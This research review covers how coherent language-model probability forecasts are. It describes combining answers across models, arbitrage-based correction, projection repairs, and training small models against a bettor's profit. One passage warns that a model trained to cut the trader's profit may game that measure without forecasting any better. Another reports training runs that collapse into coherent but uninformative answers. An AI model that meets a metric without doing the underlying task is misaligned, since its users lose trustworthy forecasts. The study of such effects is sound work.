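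Combining coherent answers from different models is certain to give a coherent set only if no logical connection links one model's questions to another's. Kotawala measured how often such combinations are incoherent, using sets of related questions from earlier consistency tests and from the prediction market Polymarket. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B each answered every set. Kotawala moved each model's answers to the nearest coherent ones, then chose at random which model's answer to use for each question. Across the 1,876 combinations, the share that were incoherent was 94% for lists of exclusive outcomes, 66% for an event and its negation, 43% for sets with an "A or B" question and 33% for sets with an "A and B" question.

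Stronger models reduced the size of the incoherence but not its frequency. With Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, 98% of the combinations about exclusive outcomes were still incoherent, but their average distance from the coherent set fell from 0.118 to 0.072. Disagreement between different models is only part of the cause, since combining four separate runs of Haiku still left between 22% and 60% of the incoherence, depending on the type of question.

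To estimate what this incoherence costs, Kotawala simulated 1,770 bets on questions with known outcomes. The bettor spread its money over related questions in proportion to the system's probabilities. Replacing those probabilities with the nearest coherent ones raised the natural logarithm of the payoff by 0.115 on average, which is about 12% more money per bet for someone who reinvests their winnings. The average gain was 0.221 for the quarter of the bets with the most incoherence, while the half with the least gained nothing.

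The figure of 0.115 depends heavily on how the bettor uses the probabilities. Suppose the system gives 0.9 and 0.3 to the only two possible results of a match. A bettor who divides money in proportion puts 75% on the first result and 25% on the second, which are already coherent probabilities. Betting with the nearest coherent answers, 0.8 and 0.2, pays 7% more if the first result happens and 20% less if the second does, so the repair is not a sure gain. Kotawala also tried two kinds of bettor who made the probabilities coherent themselves, and their gain was only 0.006 nats, too small to distinguish from zero. The Brier score, which does not depend on a betting rule, improved by 0.018 on average.

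Having the models fix the incoherence themselves worked less well than projection. Giving them search results slightly increased the incoherence. Asking another model to combine the answers removed most of it, but 15% of the combined answers were still clearly incoherent. Projection, which replaces the answers with the nearest coherent set, removed all of it in about a millisecond. But projection requires an explicit list of the logical connections between the questions, which a free-form exchange between models does not provide.

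### Correcting a forecast by arbitrage

Paleka and colleagues tested whether a trader's corrections could improve an ordinary forecaster. Their system, ArbitrageForecaster, writes a question related to the one it has to answer, such as its negation, and asks a language model for both probabilities. It then calculates what the logarithmic market maker's prices would be after a trader had secured the largest guaranteed profit, and gives the corrected price for the original question as its answer.

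One round of correction does not make the forecaster coherent, because it corrects each answer against a different question. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording of it, and 0.7 to a rewording of the second question. ArbitrageForecaster changes the first answer to about 0.55 and the second to about 0.65, so the two still disagree. Further rounds, each correcting the previous round's answers, bring them closer together, but the cost rises quickly. Applying all ten consistency rules for four rounds would take almost six million model calls, or about $2,500, for a single question.

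The researchers therefore tried only three rules, with GPT-4o mini as the underlying model. The table gives results after four rounds, for questions written from news articles. Lower is better in every column.

| Rule used for the corrections | Trader's profit on that rule | Average profit on all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
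| Reworded questions get the same answer | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Both of these rules | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not-B) | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Correcting answers against their negations nearly eliminated the profit on the negation rule. But it raised the profit on the product rule for two events from 0.062 to 0.131 and made the forecasts less accurate. Corrections based on rewordings or weighted averages improved overall coherence and the Brier score. They may have helped mainly by blending several answers, which often improves accuracy even when all the answers are to the same question.

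Paleka and colleagues concluded that the method did not reliably make forecasts more accurate, or more coherent on rules the method had not used. They also warned that a model trained to reduce the trader's profit might learn to do so without forecasting any better. This would be a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it a target.

### Why a repair can spoil a good answer

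The dominance theorem implies that moving a set of answers to the nearest coherent set lowers their total squared error whatever the outcome. The Brier scores in the table can still be worse because they cover only the original questions, whereas the theorem applies to the total error over all the related questions.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* illustrates the difference with an election. A forecaster gives a 0.40 chance that a candidate will win by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance that they will win by at least 5%. The nearest coherent answers are 0.45 and 0.45. If the real chances are 0.40 and 0.30, the first answer was exactly right and is now 0.05 too high, while the second was 0.20 too high and is now 0.15 too high. The total squared gap from the real chances falls from 0.04 to 0.025, as one would expect from the theorem, but someone who cares only about the first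 question is worse off.

Real forecasts show the same effect. The paper's test set contains 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, which GPT-5.1 answered with the help of web search. Its average Brier score was 0.1517 on the original questions but 0.1765 on their negations. The sum of each pair of answers differed from 1 by an average squared amount of 0.0468. These figures are enough to work out what would happen if one repaired each question against its negation alone. The repaired probability is midway between the direct answer and the one that the negation implies, so the average Brier score for both questions would be

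(0.1517 + 0.1765)/2 − 0.0468/4 ≈ 0.1524.

The answers to the negations would improve a great deal, while the answers to the original questions would get very slightly worse. A projection treats every answer as equally trustworthy, so it moves the better answers towards the worse ones.

Whether a repair seems to help also depends on how accuracy is measured. In experiment E-A3, Dragonevskiy projected a small model's answers about real facts onto the coherent set without any training. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% when each pair was a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% when each pair was two versions of the same claim. Accuracy can fall like this even though the squared error goes down. Suppose a claim is true, and the model gives it 0.55 in one version and 0.35 in the other. The repair changes both answers to 0.45. The number of answers on the right side of 0.5 drops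 from one to none, but the total squared error falls from 0.625 to 0.605.

The theorem's guarantee does not hold if the assumed logical connection is false. Kotawala found that projection lowered the average Brier score for three of the four types of question but raised it by 0.0027 for sets with an "A or B" question. The increase was not quite statistically significant. Kotawala attributes it to a few recorded outcomes that broke the assumed rule, as would happen if A occurred but "A or B" was recorded as "no".

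### Using the reasoning behind a forecast

A better repair needs a way to tell which of two conflicting answers to trust. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* looks for one in the reasoning that accompanied each forecast. The paper writes related questions for each original question, making groups of about seven. It then trains an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read GPT-5.1's probabilities and reasoning for the whole group and produce new probabilities. The training gives about equal weight to accuracy, coherence and staying close to GPT-5.1's answers.

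The table compares this method with several alternatives. The last column covers groups of answers that should add up to 1, including the answers to a question and its negation.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in errors in the sums |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained without the coherence penalty | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained on ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
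| Trained without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Projection onto the coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, instructed to make the answers coherent | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed all the incoherence either barely improved accuracy or reduced it. Neither leaving out the coherence penalty nor replacing the related questions with repeated forecasts of the original question detectably changed the trained model's Brier score. Removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain. So for these forecasts, coherence was mostly a by-product of weighing the evidence better.

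The penalty still made the answers considerably more coherent without measurably reducing their accuracy, which is useful to someone who has to base several connected decisions on them. But the results give little reason to expect that making a forecaster more coherent will by itself make it more accurate.

Training that targets only accuracy also tends to reduce incoherence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports training Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 questions that language models had written from news articles. The model was rewarded for naming the right outcome and for giving it a well-judged probability, with no reward for coherence. The training lowered the trader's overall profit against the model by 15%.

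### Training against a bettor

Andrews proposes adding penalties for incoherence to a model's ordinary training. These penalties need no labelled outcomes, so a developer could apply them to questions that nobody can yet answer. Dragonevskiy tested a version of this idea in experiments E-A1 to E-A3, after E-A0 showed that small models were most exploitable on negations and across question formats. Dragonevskiy wrote down each experiment's success criteria in advance, but in private files rather than a public registry.

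E-A1 used Qwen2.5 1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A control version learned only to answer yes-or-no questions about real facts. The other version had the same training, but with a bettor's profit added to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = loss on the facts + λ × bettor's profit.

The weight λ on the bettor's profit was 1. If the model gave a claim probability p and its negation probability p′, the bettor could trade one against the other for a guaranteed profit of |p + p′ − 1|/2. It could also trade the same claim between the Russian and English formats from E-A0, for half the difference between the model's two answers. The researcher trained each version four times from different random starting points and tested it on claims it had not seen.

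Results varied widely across the four runs. The bettor's median profit on negations fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the control, but average accuracy also dropped. One run had little exploitability and about the same accuracy as the control. Two others did no better than chance on questions that require a short chain of reasoning, such as whether Ann is taller than Cara if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cara.

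Dragonevskiy found that models could collapse in two ways. In one, every probability moved to 0.5, which is uninformative. In the other, the model gave extreme probabilities that had little to do with the truth. The penalty cannot prevent either outcome, because the probabilities are coherent in both cases.

The next experiment, E-A1b, added a term for accuracy on the claims that the bettor could trade. For each such claim of known truth, the extra loss was

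μ(p − t)²,

where t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and μ was 0.5. This is the Brier score multiplied by a constant. The dominance theorem suggests that the two penalties should not conflict. Dragonevskiy also reduced λ to 0.3 and increased the number of runs to ten. Every 200 steps, a test on separate claims measured accuracy and exploitability, and the experiment kept the best version of each model.

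The table gives averages over the runs, with the spread in accuracy between runs left out.

| | Before training | E-A1: facts only | E-A1: facts and bettor | E-A1b: facts only | E-A1b: facts, bettor and accuracy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Average profit between formats | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 86% | 79% | 83% | 85% |
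| Accuracy on chains of reasoning | 72% | 95% | 70% | 94% | 91% |

The results met all the criteria set in advance. One criterion required at least eight of the ten runs to avoid collapse, and exactly eight did. The model also became more coherent on chains of comparisons that the bettor had never traded. Training with the bettor and the accuracy term lowered the average guaranteed loss on these chains from about 0.004 to 0.0015, while training on facts alone raised it to 0.020.

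The experiment shows that training can remove most of this exploitability without making a model less accurate. It does not show an improvement in accuracy, since the difference between 85% and 83% on new facts is smaller than the variation between runs. The questions, such as which city is a country's capital, also had known answers, so the result may not carry over to forecasts of future events.

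### What the bettor contributed

The accuracy term introduced in E-A1b might have caused some of its success. To test this, Dragonevskiy removed the bettor in E-A3 and kept everything else the same. The median profit on negations then fell only from 0.282 to 0.118, compared with 0.0015 when the bettor was included. The accuracy term helps here because it pushes a true claim towards 1 and its negation towards 0, which brings their sum closer to 1. It did not reduce profits on trades between formats, where the average was 0.137 without the bettor, slightly above the control's 0.116, and 0.041 with the bettor.

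A second model family gave similar results. In six runs with Phi-3.5-mini, the average profit on negations fell from 0.221 to 0.076 and the average profit between formats halved, while accuracy on facts was 82%, compared with 78% for the control. The researcher then tested this model on negations worded "it is false that", a phrase that had not appeared in training. Its median profit was 0.005, well above its nearly perfect figure for the training wording but far below the control's 0.126. The model had therefore learned more than a single phrase, although part of the improvement was specific to the training wording.

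Training was less stable in a larger model. Experiment E-A2 applied the same settings to Qwen2.5 7B and eliminated the median profit on negations, but one of the four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts, about chance, and another narrowly missed the standard for stability. Later trials that put less weight on the bettor's profit or more on accuracy avoided the collapse, but each setting had only two runs.

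All these bettors were given the logical connections between claims in advance. E-A2 also tried a small neural network that had to learn them. It could bet on four connected pairs of claims and four unconnected decoy pairs. Its inputs were the prices and surface features such as shared words, and it learned only from its profits. By the end, it placed about 75% of its stakes on the connected pairs, up from about half. The 1.5B model trained against this network became roughly as coherent as the one trained against the exact bettor, but its accuracy on chains of reasoning was only 74% and varied widely between runs.

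### Coherence through near-certainty

The near-zero guaranteed loss of Qwen2.5 7B in E-A0, before any of this training, may reflect blanket confidence. In E-A3, Dragonevskiy measured that confidence by giving each probability p the score

1 − H(p)/H(0.5), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 0.5. The score is 0 for an answer of 0.5, about 0.53 for 0.9, about 0.92 for 0.99 and 1 for complete certainty.

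The 1.5B model's scores were between 0.3 and 0.7. The 7B model's scores were close to 1 for almost every kind of claim, with tenth percentiles between 0.70 and 0.94 depending on the kind. Many of the claims were about invented things, and a model should give these probabilities near 0.5 because it has no information about them. When two answers are both close to 0 or 1, they either agree almost exactly or disagree strongly, so a median of zero shows only that most pairs agree.

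Comparing a model's scores on real and invented claims can distinguish well-founded confidence from confidence in everything, which guaranteed loss cannot do. SmolLM3 3B, the only model in E-A0 from another family, scored between 0.34 and 0.48 higher on real claims than on invented ones. It was confident mainly where it could have known the answer, even though its median guaranteed loss was higher than the 7B model's.
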